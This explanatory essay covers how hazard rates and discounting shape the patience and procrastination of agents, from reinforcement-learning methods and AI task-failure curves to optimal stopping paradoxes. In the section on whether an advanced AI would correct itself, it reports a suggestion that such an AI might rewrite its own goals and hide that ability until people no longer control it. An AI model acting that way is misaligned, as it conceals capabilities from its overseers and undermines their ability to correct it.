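An agent that learns it is robust may also be wearing out with age. Halevy models this with a *frailty*, a number that differs between individuals and multiplies the hazard at every age. Nobody knows their own frailty at birth, and the hazard for any given frailty rises exponentially with age. Surviving lowers an agent's estimate of its frailty, but ageing pushes its expected hazard up. If beliefs about frailty start out as Sozou's prior, the expected hazard falls over time only if the rate at which ageing raises the hazard, in percent per year, is lower than the initial expected hazard.

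Suppose the water machine's expected hazard starts at 2%. If wear raises its true hazard by 1% of its current value every year, the true hazard will be 2.7 times as high after a century, but the expected hazard will have fallen to 1.2%. If the yearly increase is 3% instead, the expected hazard will have risen to 2.9% after a century, and a surviving machine should become less patient.

Halevy hoped this model would be realistic for people, but the condition is very hard to meet for death. The Swiss figures from Efimov and colleagues imply that a person's hazard is still far below 1% at the age of thirty and grows by about 9% a year after that. No plausible spread of frailties would offset that growth. The theory is more convincing for broken promises, or for machines that wear slowly and vary widely in quality.

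### Software that plans with many discount factors

Reinforcement learning normally uses a single discount factor γ, which amounts to assuming a known hazard. The usual learning methods rely on this, because they estimate the value of one situation from the value of the next, and the calculation is simple only if each step of delay costs the same fraction. Fedus and colleagues found a way around the problem using the identity

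∫ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1 + kt)

where γ runs from 0 to 1. A hyperbolic discount is therefore an average of exponential ones. Their agent learns many values for each action at once, each with its own discount factor, and adds them up with suitable weights. The total approximates the value of the action under an unknown hazard.

They first tried this in a small simulated world where the agent only chooses which path to take. The first path is 1 step long and ends in a reward of 1, the second takes 4 steps for a reward of 2, the third takes 9 steps for a reward of 3, and so on. Each attempt has its own hidden hazard, drawn from Sozou's prior with a mean of 5% a step, and the agent gets the reward only if it survives to the end. The 16-step and 25-step paths, with rewards of 4 and 5, tie for the best at 2.2 on average. An agent that assumed the hazard was exactly 5% would value the 25-step path at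 only 1.4 and choose the 9-step path.

The hyperbolic agent estimated the values of the paths almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.002. Agents with a single discount factor had errors between 0.57 and 2.8, even though one had a γ tuned to pick the right path. The advantage depended on roughly the right prior. When the agent assumed a mean hazard twice the true one, its error rose to 0.49. When the hazards were drawn from a uniform distribution instead of Sozou's prior, its error was 0.24, hardly better than the 0.27 of the best agent with a single discount factor.

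Fedus and colleagues then added the method to Rainbow, a strong game-playing program, and it improved on the original in 14 of 19 Atari video games. To find out why, they built another version that also learned values for many discount factors but used only one to choose its moves. This version did nearly as well, so most of the improvement came from learning to predict rewards over several horizons, and little came from choosing moves hyperbolically. That makes sense, because the hazards in Atari games don't vary in a way that makes hyperbolic discounting useful.

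The path experiment also left out learning from survival, because the agent made no decisions after its first move. In a longer task, an agent that used the same weights at every step would always act as if it had just started. To keep to its plans, it would have to shift weight towards the higher discount factors the longer it survived.

### How AI agents fail on long tasks

Researchers have few records of AI systems ending, but thousands of AI agents failing at tasks. The same mathematics applies if we count a failed attempt as the ending and measure time by how long the work would take a person. The research organisation METR has collected such data, mostly on software tasks, and summarises each agent by its *50% time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

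*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. This might be because a long task is a chain of small ones, and failing any of them ruins the whole. Doubling a task's length would square the agent's chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Tasks it completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as tasks it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR had measured a quarter rather than a third, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

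A constant hazard fit people less well. They completed about half the tasks that took an hour and a half, so it would predict a success rate of about 6% at twelve hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from mistakes.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, in which the chance of completing a task of length t is

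S(t) = e^(−(t/c)^κ)

Here c sets the time scale and κ (kappa) sets the shape. A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard, a κ above 1 gives a rising hazard and a κ below 1 gives a falling one. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but Hamilton found no link between κ and model size.

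This persuaded Ord, who withdrew the earlier hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The change considerably alters the predictions for tasks much longer or shorter than an agent's 50% horizon. With a κ of 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour has a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task, compared with 6% under a constant hazard. But it can reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about three seconds, compared with 52 seconds under a constant hazard.

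METR's own curve uses a different formula and fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but Ord points out that its 99% horizon is about twenty times as long. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than ten thousand tasks. The data therefore provide little evidence about how reliable agents are when they need to be very reliable.

### When a falling hazard is only a mixture

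If the hazard really falls as an agent works, getting through the first hour makes the agent safer in the second, perhaps because it has understood the problem or fixed its early mistakes. But the curves could also fall because attempts at hard tasks tend to fail sooner, leaving mostly easy ones. Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, with a constant hazard of 1% a minute on easy tasks and 3% on hard ones. The average hazard starts at 2%. After a hundred minutes, 88% of the surviving attempts are on easy tasks, so the average hazard is 1.2%, even though no attempt has become safer. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

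Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that if tasks can differ in difficulty, a fitted κ gives only a lower limit on the true κ within each task. A fitted value of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises as the agent works. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard, mixed tasks of different difficulty and obtained a fitted κ of 0.53.

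Running the same task several times helps to separate the two explanations. An agent's repeated attempts at a task would often have mixed results if tasks of the same length were all equally hard, but would mostly agree if some were easy and others nearly impossible. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of sets of repeated attempts in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. This suggests that much of the apparent fall comes from differences between tasks.

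Zhao used the repeated attempts to estimate κ within tasks and found no evidence that it was below 1 for any model. In the older release of METR's data, the estimates for all five leading models pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer release, the estimates for nine out of ten models did too, but none did when Zhao kept only tasks whose length was measured by timing people.

Even these results rest on the assumption that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a task that lasts only an hour. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next step. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got all 24 steps of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 attempts, but got the same 24 steps right in only 573 when they began a 48-step chain. A model from another developer, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on longer chains. The biggest single cause seems to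 have been the longer list of numbers in the instructions.

So an agent can be less reliable from early on because the whole task is longer, and this looks the same as a hazard that rises as it works if the data only record whether it finished. Nobody knows whether this also happens in METR's software tasks, which are very different from arithmetic chains. For now, there is little support for the claim that AI agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

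### What an agent can infer from its own record

An agent partway through a task of unknown difficulty can still use the falling hazard curve to predict its risk. In the example with easy and hard tasks, an agent that has lasted a hundred minutes should expect a hazard of 1.2% for the next minute, because it is probably on an easy task. The prediction is the same whether the hazard has fallen or the agent has only learned that it was low.

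An agent that took its good record as proof that it was becoming more reliable would be overconfident in three cases. If it starts a new task, its expected hazard goes back to 2%, because it has learned about the old task and not about itself. If it can already tell that a task is hard, it should expect a hazard of 3% however long it has lasted. If it adds work to a task that is going well, it may make the whole task harder, as happened with the arithmetic chains.

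A long-lived machine could make the same mistake about its own survival. Surviving a century of work in one town is evidence about how often that town floods and how willing that owner is to keep the machine. If the machine is sold or moved, much of that evidence no longer applies, and its discount rate should rise towards its initial value.

An agent can get better evidence by attempting the same task several times and recording whether each attempt is still correct at fixed points. Zhao recommends recording such checkpoints when testing agents. Checkpoints can also make the work more reliable. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct answer to step 24 and set the remaining 24 steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to about its level on short chains. In practice, someone has to verify the answer at the checkpoint first.

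## Why an agent may put off what it planned to do

A machine that learns about its hazard by surviving keeps to its plans, but people often abandon a plan without having learned anything new. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) give the example of an unpleasant job that takes seven hours if done on 1 April or eight hours if done on 15 April. They suggest that in February almost everyone would choose the seven hours, but that on 1 April most of us would put the job off. They offer this as a common observation, not as the result of an experiment.

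The two dates are a fortnight apart whenever you choose, so discounting at a fixed rate can't explain the switch. O'Donoghue and Rabin explain it by *present bias*, which means giving extra weight to whatever happens now. In their model, a person counts the present in full and multiplies everything later by β (beta), a number between 0 and 1:

U = u₀ + β(γu₁ + γ²u₂ + γ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ and u₁ measure how good or bad the present and the next period are, and γ is the ordinary discount factor. When β is 1, this is exponential discounting.

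Suppose β is 1/2 and γ is 1. In February both jobs are in the future, so the seven-hour job feels like 3.5 hours of work and the eight-hour job feels like 4, and you prefer the earlier one. On 1 April the seven hours count in full while the eight still feel like four, so you wait. Any β below 7/8 produces the same change of preference.

On 1 April you prefer to delay, so it isn't obvious that delaying leaves you worse off by your own reckoning. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge such cases by what you would want if you weighted all future periods equally, as you did in February. By that standard you have worked an extra hour for nothing, and the delay is procrastination.

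### Naive and sophisticated agents

A *naive* agent wrongly expects its future self to share its present preferences and carry out its plan. A *sophisticated* agent knows that it will be just as biased later. Both can procrastinate, but usually for different lengths of time.

Suppose you go to the cinema every Saturday, and the next four films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to you. You must miss one of them to write a report for work, and the report is worth the same whenever you finish it. Without present bias, you would write it on the first Saturday and miss the worst film.

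If you are naive and β is 1/2, missing today's film is a loss of 3, while missing next week's feels like a loss of only 2.5. You go to the cinema and plan to write the report next week. Next Saturday you compare 5 with 4, and the week after you compare 8 with 6.5, so you put the report off both times. You finally write it on the last Saturday and miss the film you most wanted to see.

If you are sophisticated, you work backwards. You know that on the third Saturday you would go to the cinema and so miss the best film. On the second Saturday you are therefore choosing between losing 5 now and losing 13 later, which feels like 6.5, so you write the report. On the first Saturday you know you will do this, so it is safe to wait a week.

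Foresight is less helpful when the temptation is to act too soon. Suppose you have a free ticket to one of the four films. Without present bias, you would wait for the best. A naive person gives in on the third Saturday and sees the film worth 8. A sophisticated person foresees giving in then, and would take the film worth 5 on the second Saturday because waiting for the film worth 8 would feel worth only 4. The sophisticated person foresees this too, and so uses the ticket on the first Saturday, for the film worth 3.

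### A longer life can mean endless delay

The naive film-goer finishes the report because there is a last Saturday on which to write it. A machine that is equally likely to be shut down in every period never reaches a point it knows is its last chance, so its expected lifespan can determine whether it acts at all.

Suppose the water machine only has to connect the last length of pipe. It loses 1 unit of something it values on the day it does the job, and the job brings 20 units afterwards, whether or not the machine survives to see them. Its β is 0.9, and it is not otherwise impatient. Doing the job today is worth 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17. Doing it tomorrow would be worth 0.9 × (20 − 1) = 17.1 if the machine were sure to survive the night.

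With a hazard of 1% a day, doing the job tomorrow is worth only 16.9, so the machine connects the pipe today. With a hazard of 0.1% a day, doing it tomorrow is worth 17.08, so the machine waits. It prefers tomorrow to today when its expected lifespan is more than about 171 days. The next day it faces the same choice. If it is naive, it will wait every day until it breaks down, and the town will never get its water. A sophisticated machine with the 0.1% hazard would accept a delay of up to five days, but would do the job at once if it expected to wait any longer.

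In this example, danger cures procrastination and safety brings it back. The effect depends on present bias and on a cost that falls on the day of the work, and a machine may have neither. (Agents without present bias can also wait for ever, for other reasons.)

### The blackbird's change of mind

An unknown hazard leads an agent to discount hyperbolically, but Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) show in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that it predicts the opposite of the behavior in the tax example. The hazard there is the chance that the job will go away, perhaps because Congress repeals the tax or an accountant brother-in-law does the work. That chance is a reason to choose the later date. But if the job is still there at the end of March, it was probably never likely to go away, so you have less reason to postpone it than you had in February.

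A hazard that falls on a known schedule doesn't explain procrastination either. You would have known in February what the risk would be between 1 and 15 April, so your preference shouldn't change before April. Dasgupta and Maskin trace the confusion to two meanings of "hyperbolic discounting". In Sozou's model, the term describes a comparison of different choices, while in the tax example it describes one choice considered at two different times.

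Their own explanation is uncertainty about *when* a payoff will arrive. They imagine a blackbird waiting beside a raspberry bush. Crows may come and eat everything, at a hazard rate λ. The berries will most likely ripen on day T, but each day before that there is a chance q that they ripen early. If the berries are worth V, waiting for them is worth

V × [∫ q e^(−λt) dt + (1 − qT) e^(−λT)]

where the integral runs from 0 to T. The first term covers early ripening and the second covers ripening on the expected day. A blackberry bush some distance away offers more calories but will probably ripen later, and the bird can watch only one bush at a time.

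Suppose the raspberries hold 100 calories and should ripen in ten days, while the blackberries hold 125 and should ripen in twenty. Crows come at a rate of 5% a day, and q is 4% for both bushes. At the start, the raspberries are worth 68 calories to the bird and the blackberries 72, so it watches the blackberries. If eight days pass with no crows and no ripe fruit, the raspberries are then worth 91 and the blackberries 87, so the bird moves to the raspberries.

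As the bird waits, both harvests get closer, which raises their value, but they also lose some of their chance of coming early, which lowers it. When the two bushes are worth the same to the bird, the first effect is equal for both, but the second is larger for the blackberries because the reward is bigger. From then on, the blackberries are worth less to the bird than the other harvest.

The bird's change of mind is rational because it has learned that the fruit did not ripen early. It therefore isn't time-inconsistent in the sense used here, and it would gain nothing by preventing itself from switching. If both ripening dates were certain, its preference would never change, and an urge to switch would be a mistake.

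Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that animals feel this urge even when the dates are certain. Evolution would have shaped their urges for the usual case, in which food may come early, and an animal can't directly observe the odds in a particular case. They support this with pigeon experiments that Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green began in 1972. A pigeon chose between a small early meal and a larger late one, and could later change its choice. It could also peck a third key that removed the chance to change. Few pigeons used this key often at first. Those that came to use it regularly were mostly ones that had often switched from the large meal to the small one.

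This fits the theory, because a bird would need many rounds to discover that the meals never came early. It also fits a simpler account in which pigeons are present-biased for some other reason and gradually learn to control it. The theory is less convincing about putting off taxes. Dasgupta and Maskin extend their proof to unpleasant payoffs, but someone choosing between two fixed dates knows when the work will come, so they have to treat the delay as an urge triggered in a situation it doesn't suit.

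The result also holds only if the odds meet certain conditions. If the raspberries were the only fruit that could ripen early during a particular week, a week without ripe fruit would make them less attractive and leave the chance of early blackberries unchanged. Dasgupta and Maskin accept that some species may face choices of this kind and show no reversals.

### Growing more patient without breaking plans

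An agent's discounting can change as it ages without making it time-inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out exactly when this is possible. Let dₙ(t) be the weight that an agent of age n gives to a reward it will receive at age t. The agent will keep to its plans in every environment if and only if, for each age n, there is a number αₙ such that

dₙ(t) = αₙ × d₁(t) for every t from n onwards

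To keep to its plan, an agent may rescale its remaining weights as it ages, but it must keep their proportions the same. The machine that learned about its hazard by surviving meets this condition, because each year of survival raises all its remaining weights by the same factor. So does an agent that knows its lifespan in advance and weights every year of it equally. If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, only exponential discounting meets the condition.

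An agent that always looks the same distance ahead can keep putting off what it planned to do. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts only rewards from the current step and the next. It can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward grows from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At every step the agent plans to collect the larger reward at the next one, so it never collects anything. An agent that discounts exponentially with a γ of 0.9 would collect the reward at the third step, when it is worth 3/4.

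Small departures from the condition, such as rounding errors, do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove a limit on the agent's loss that shrinks as the weights it uses at different ages get closer to agreement. Many game-playing programs look a fixed number of moves ahead, which is technically inconsistent, but Lattimore and Hutter say serious trouble seems rare because few games offer rewards like those in the example.

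One consistent scheme, which Hutter and his colleagues call power discounting, gives a reward at age t the weight 1/t^p, where p is a fixed number above 1. The weight for each age never changes, so the agent never disagrees with its earlier plans, but its planning horizon grows in proportion to its age. With p equal to 2, half the remaining weight always falls before the agent doubles its current age, so it plans mostly for the next year or so at age one and mostly for the next century or so at age one hundred. Its designers don't have to guess how long it will last. But this agent grows more patient even if nothing suggests that it is safe, whereas a machine that learns from survival would not.

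Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested power discounting in a small simulated world. At each step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or continue along a six-step path that ended in a reward of 1,000. For about 100 steps it took only the small rewards. It then began to alternate, collecting the large reward and going back to the small one for a few steps, then for fewer steps each time. By the end of the 200 steps it was pursuing only the large reward. Its total reward was 15,412, compared with 33,000 for an agent that was patient throughout and 792 for one that never was. The researchers did not detect the agent breaking any of its plans.

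They also tested hyperbolic agents that did not adjust their weights with age. At one setting, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then to set out for the large one. It never set out, and finished with 792.

Both behaviours illustrate the theory, but the published settings don't fully explain them. The agent with power discounting used a p of 1.01. At the first step, it should have valued the reward of 1,000 at about 160, and all the small rewards it would give up on the way at only about 10. With either this agent's settings or the hyperbolic agent's, a perfect planner would have chosen the large reward from the start. The software chose actions by sampling possible futures, so planning errors may have contributed to the delays. The run is therefore weak evidence that the growing horizon caused the change at around step 100.

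### Whether an advanced AI would correct itself

Miller and Yampolskiy warn that AI theorists often implicitly assume that a rational machine would be time-consistent. Economists call an agent rational if it can rank all its options without contradiction and picks the one it ranks highest. An agent can meet this definition every day and still rank the same options differently on different days.

In one example, an agent divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On Monday it considers a choice between a reward of 16 on Tuesday and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. These are worth 8 and 10 to it, so it hopes to wait for the 30. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it takes the 16.

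Miller and Yampolskiy think an advanced AI could acquire time-inconsistent preferences by copying them from people, or could develop them unpredictably from its code. They think the second route would "almost certainly" lead to inconsistency, because most ways of discounting do. This is too confident, because designers commonly train software with a single discount factor, γ, which gives consistent discounting, so discount functions are not a random draw from all possible ones. But training a system with a consistent objective doesn't guarantee that its own preferences will be consistent.

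A machine that noticed the problem would have a reason to fix it. The agent in the example could rewrite its preferences on Monday so that it kept counting days from Monday. On Tuesday it would then divide the 16 by two and the 30 by three, and wait. This change satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition, since the agent's weights stop changing. It is also an exception to the usual expectation that an agent will protect its preferences from change, because the agent changes its future preferences to protect its present ones.

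Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that the agent might instead bind its future self by leaving it with fewer resources, less intelligence or less information, so that following the old plan would be its safest choice. But this weakened self may handle surprises badly.

They also list reasons the agent might leave its preferences alone. Its designers may have blocked such changes, or the agent may dislike changing itself. It may find binding itself easier than rewriting itself, or have more urgent things to do. It might also wait until people no longer control it, to avoid revealing that it can rewrite its own goals. Their last reason is that time passes at different rates for fast-moving objects, which complicates any rule based on elapsed time.

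Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that can't change its preferences but knows how they will shift. It can treat its future selves as other players in a game and choose the best plan that they will follow. The agent that never collected its growing reward could then stop at the second step and take a reward of 2/3. But there may be several such plans, and nothing determines which one all the selves will follow. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to build time-consistent agents.

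All these remedies require a sophisticated agent. A naive machine sees nothing to correct because it expects to connect the pipe tomorrow. It could discover its mistake from a record of its broken plans, so a long-lived machine with a good memory is more likely to become sophisticated than one that starts afresh each day.

### Experiments with deadlines

If having plenty of time encourages delay, people should do less when they have longer to do it. Shu and Gneezy (2010), in *Procrastination of enjoyable experiences*, tested this with pleasures, which people have no obvious reason to avoid. According to a summary of the research, *#80 Someday Never Comes*, people who visited a city for two weeks saw more of its sights on average than people who had lived there for a year. People were less likely to use café gift certificates that expired in two months than ones that expired in three weeks.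 Free cinema tickets with later expiry dates also went unused more often.

The sightseeing result is weak evidence, because tourists travel to see sights and residents have jobs to go to. The certificates make a closer comparison, since the reward was the same and people with more time could do everything the others could. Gift Shop Magazine (2009) quotes a draft in which Shu and Gneezy say that people with longer to complete an enjoyable task expect to be more likely to complete it, but are less likely to. A naive agent would behave this way, but so would someone who forgot about the certificate.

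The best-known study of deadlines can no longer be used as evidence. *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002) reported an experiment in which 60 people were paid to find errors in three texts over three weeks. Participants earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost $1 for each day they were late. One group had weekly deadlines, another chose its own, and the third had only a final deadline. The paper reported that weekly deadlines produced the best work and a final deadline alone produced the worst.

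The journal retracted the paper on 2 September 2026. Ynetnews reported in *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation* that the journal could not confirm that the data were authentic and complete, and that both authors agreed to the retraction. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged "serious anomalies" in the data. Wertenbroch wrote in a response to the data analysts' posts that the problems invalidate the paper's key findings.

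Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, repeated the proofreading study with 124 people and twice the pay. The type of deadline had no significant effect on the number of errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. Many participants never finished, and even the group with weekly deadlines submitted only 52% of its texts. An almost identical experiment with 120 people a year earlier gave nearly the same results.

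One part of the original account did hold up. About nine in ten of the people who could set themselves binding deadlines did so, although doing so could only cost them money. A purely naive person would see no need for such a deadline, which suggests that many people have some idea that they will procrastinate. But the deadlines they chose did not measurably help them.

Other experiments also give little support to the idea that people get more done when they have less time. Hyndman and Bisin describe a study by Burger, Charness and Lynham that offered people $95 for 75 hours of studying over five weeks. More than 60% finished when they had only the final deadline, compared with about 40% of those who also had weekly targets. Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2022), in *Procrastination and the non‐monotonic effect of deadlines on task completion*, invited people to fill in a survey that earned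 money for charity, with a deadline of a week, a month or no deadline at all. The one-month deadline produced the fewest responses, as Shu and Gneezy might have expected, but having no deadline produced the most.

These experiments varied the time available for a task but not how long anyone expected to live. The owner of a café certificate knows when it expires and loses only a coffee, whereas an agent whose life ends loses all its opportunities at once and, with a constant hazard, gets no notice of the date. The results are more relevant to operators who set due dates for a machine's tasks. They could give a machine a week to connect a pipe even if they meant to keep the machine running for centuries. A naive machine would then have a last Saturday on which it could do the job, which it would not have from its lifespan alone.

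## When waiting always looks better than acting

An agent without present bias can also put something off forever. Even if it weighs every day equally and predicts its own choices correctly, it may never act, because it would always get more by acting later.

Suppose the water machine has a button that it can press only once. Pressing it in year t gives the town t units of water, so the town gets nothing if the machine presses it today, 10 units if it waits ten years and 1,000 if it waits a thousand. If the machine breaks down before pressing the button, the town gets nothing.

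### The stopping rule

Let V(t) be the payoff from acting at time t. An agent with a constant hazard rate λ and a constant rate of pure time preference ρ values a plan to act at time t at

V(t) × e^(−(λ+ρ)t)

Waiting a little longer raises this value as long as

V′(t)/V(t) > λ + ρ

Here V′(t) is the amount by which the payoff is growing per unit of time, so the left side is its percentage growth rate. The agent should wait while the payoff grows faster than λ + ρ, and act when growth slows to that rate. (If growth might slow down and later speed up again, the agent has to compare the dates directly.)

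The button's payoff grows by 1 unit a year, so its growth rate in year t is 1/t. If ρ is zero, the machine should press when 1/t equals λ, which happens in year 1/λ, after exactly one expected lifespan. With a hazard of 2% a year, that is fifty years. In year 10, waiting another year would add 10% to the payoff at a 2% risk of losing it. By year 50, the gain from waiting another year has fallen to 2%, which only matches the risk.

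The machine's chance of living to press the button is e^(−1), or 37%, whatever its hazard rate, because a safer machine waits proportionally longer. If its hazard were 0.01% a year, it would wait ten thousand years. It would deliver far more on average, about 3,700 units compared with 18, but the town would still have a 63% chance of getting nothing.

Impatience changes this. If ρ is 3% a year, the first machine waits twenty years and has a 67% chance of pressing, while the safer one waits thirty-three years and is almost certain to press.

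A forum post, *An optimal stopping paradox*, describes the same problem using a company whose value grows by a fixed amount each year and which may fail at any moment. The owner's choice changes over time because there is more to lose each year, and an owner who plans to sell after one expected lifespan will still want to sell when the time comes. The post mistakenly argues that the choice is identical at every moment, so the owner must sell at once or never.

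How the risk varies over time matters as well as its average. The table shows when four machines, each with an expected lifespan of fifty years, should press the button if ρ is zero.

| Risk of ending | Best year to press | Chance of living to press | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 2% a year | 50 | 37% | 18 |
| Rising in proportion to age | 40 | 61% | 24 |
| Falling with the square root of age | 100 | 14% | 14 |
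| None until year 50, then certain | Just before 50 | 100% | 50 |

The machine that knows its last day does best because it can wait without risk. The machine with the falling hazard waits the longest and is the least likely to deliver anything. If it survives to year 50, its hazard has dropped to 1.4% while the button's value is still growing at 2%, so it keeps waiting.

### When the machine doesn't know its hazard

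If the machine has Sozou's prior for an unknown hazard, with a mean of k, a plan to press in year t is worth t/(1 + kt) on average, which always rises with t. With a k of 2% a year, a plan to press in year 50 is worth 25 units, one for year 450 is worth 45, and one for year 4,950 is worth 49.5. The value approaches 50 but never reaches it.

The stopping rule gives the same result. The machine's discount rate in year t is 1/(50 + t), which is always below the button's growth rate of 1/t. Each year it survives, the machine has more reason to think it is safe, so it never presses the button. It is certain to break down eventually, and the town will get nothing, even though the machine reasoned correctly and never departed from a plan.

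Adding even a small known danger makes the wait finite. If floods destroy 0.01% of machines every year, in addition to the unknown hazard, the machine should press in about year 683. It has about a 6% chance of lasting that long, so the town will probably still get nothing. If floods destroy 1% of machines a year, it should press in year 50.

### More patient agents usually stop later

In *Discounting, Values, and Decisions* (2013), Quah and Strulovici prove that a more patient agent never stops earlier than a less patient one, even if payoffs are random and the agents learn as they go. They call one agent more patient than another if the ratio of its discount weights to the other's never falls as the delay grows. With constant rates, this means that its λ + ρ is lower. A more patient job-seeker searches for longer, for example, and a more patient experimenter spends longer on untested methods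 before settling for a familiar one.

A longer expected lifespan doesn't always make an agent more patient in this sense. A machine with an expected lifespan of sixty years and a hazard that rises in proportion to its age should press the button in year 48, while a machine with an expected lifespan of fifty years and a constant hazard should wait until year 50. The first machine has a lower hazard when young but a higher one later, so the theorem doesn't determine which should wait longer.

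The theorem also requires that stopping never brings a loss. In an earlier version, *Discounting and Patience in Optimal Stopping and Control Problems* (2010), Quah and Strulovici give the example of a chore that gets worse with time. Suppose repairing a leak takes 100 units of effort now and 3% more each year. A machine that discounts at 1% a year should repair the leak at once, but one that discounts at 5% should wait until the last possible moment. If the discounting comes from the risk of breaking down, waiting is better for the second machine because it may break down before it has to do the work. For chores of this kind, an agent that expects to live longer should act sooner.

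Agents must also be free to stop at any time. Suppose a two-year project brings a gain of 10 this year and a loss of 12 next year, and an agent must accept both years or neither. A perfectly patient agent refuses. An agent that gives next year half the weight of this year accepts, because it counts the loss as only 6, so it stops later than the patient agent. If both could leave after the first year, both would accept the project and leave with the gain of 10.

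The result can also fail if agents control how fast they work. Quah and Strulovici describe a task with an early stage that an agent can get through slowly and pleasantly or quickly at a small loss. A patient agent hurries through it to reach the large rewards that follow, and so finishes the whole task sooner. A long-lived water machine might likewise dig faster than a short-lived one, if digging faster wears out parts that only matter later.

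When the conditions hold, the extra waiting is deferral. Quah and Strulovici show that a perfectly patient agent would rather leave the stopping decision to the more patient of two others. But they assume that the payoff from stopping is bounded, and they compare only agents that have a best time to stop, which some agents lack.

### Why immortal agents are lazy

Under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy", Hutter describes an agent that can earn holidays by working. Working √l days in a row earns l days of holiday, so ten days of work earn a hundred days of holiday. Each day of holiday gives a reward of 1 and each day of work gives nothing. The agent doesn't discount.

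If the agent knows it will live for 110 days, it should work for the first 10 and take the remaining 100 as holiday. An eleventh day of work would earn 21 more days of holiday, but the agent would not live to take them. If it alternated between two days of work and four days off, it would get only about 73 days of holiday.

With a life of 1,001,000 days, or about 2,700 years, the agent should work for 1,000 days and take a million off. In this example, the longer-lived agent prepares for much longer than the first agent before starting its holiday, but that work takes up only 0.1% of its life instead of 9%.

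An agent with no limit on its lifespan never has a reason to stop working. After s days of work, one more day always earns another 2s + 1 days of holiday, and the agent would live long enough to take them. It therefore works for ever and gets a total reward of zero.

Judging the agent by its average daily reward would not help. Hutter points out that what happens in any finite stretch of time does not affect the average over an infinite life. An agent that wasted a million years before starting a sensible routine would have the same average as one that started today, so an agent judged this way would have no reason to start today.

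### Payoffs with no best moment

Philosophers and AI researchers have described many such *procrastination paradoxes*. In an early one from 1983, the philosopher John Pollock imagined a wine that improves for ever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes the question "When should we drink it?" Whenever you open the bottle, you would have done better to wait another day, but if you always wait, you never taste the wine.

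An agent can wait forever even when the payoff is bounded. Suppose a button is worth 1/2 after one step, 3/4 after two, 7/8 after three and so on. Its value never reaches 1, but an agent that faces no danger and does not discount will always wait for the next small gain. With a hazard of 1% a step, the agent should press after six steps, when the button is worth about 0.98.

Danger doesn't always make an agent stop waiting, though. In another version, you start with 1 unit and may toss a coin as often as you like. Heads triples your winnings, while tails ends the game and leaves you with nothing. One more toss always raises your average winnings by half, so an agent that maximises its average keeps tossing until it loses everything, which takes two tosses on average. If you planned to stop after ten tosses, you would have one chance in 1,024 of winning 59,049 units, for an average of about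 58.

Waiting may also cause losses. If a button gains 2 units of value a day and the agent loses 1 unit for each day it waits, the agent's prospects improve every day, but its actual losses keep growing for as long as it waits.

*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, by Bartha, Barker and Hájek, traces such cases to a gap between the value that a series of choices approaches and the value of the choice at its limit. For the machine with the unknown hazard, plans to press the button in year 100, year 1,000 and year 10,000 have values that climb towards 50. Waiting for ever is the limit of those plans but is worth zero. Bartha and colleagues add that the agents in such cases can be exploited, though their preferences have no obvious defect. For example, a trader could keep charging the machine a small fee to postpone pressing the button by another year.

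### Saving for a feast that never comes

The economist Tjalling Koopmans met the same difficulty when he asked how much a society should save. *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Shiell, 2005) explains that if the population grows steadily and everyone's welfare counts equally, a society can save now so that a later, larger generation can splurge. The later the splurge, the more people can share in it. Each generation therefore does better by postponing it, and in the limit everyone saves everything. Koopmans called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

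Koopmans (1975), in his Nobel lecture *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, gives the example of a population that grows by 3% a year. No best plan exists unless the society discounts future welfare by at least 3% a year. This matches the stopping rule, because the number of people at the feast grows at the same rate and only an equally high discount rate can offset that growth.

The water machine could fall into the same trap with an ordinary lifespan. Suppose it has a hazard of 2% a year and can enlarge its pipe factory by 5% a year as long as it delivers no water. Each year's growth in the amount it could supply outweighs the risk of not surviving that year, so it keeps building, even though it expects to last only fifty years.

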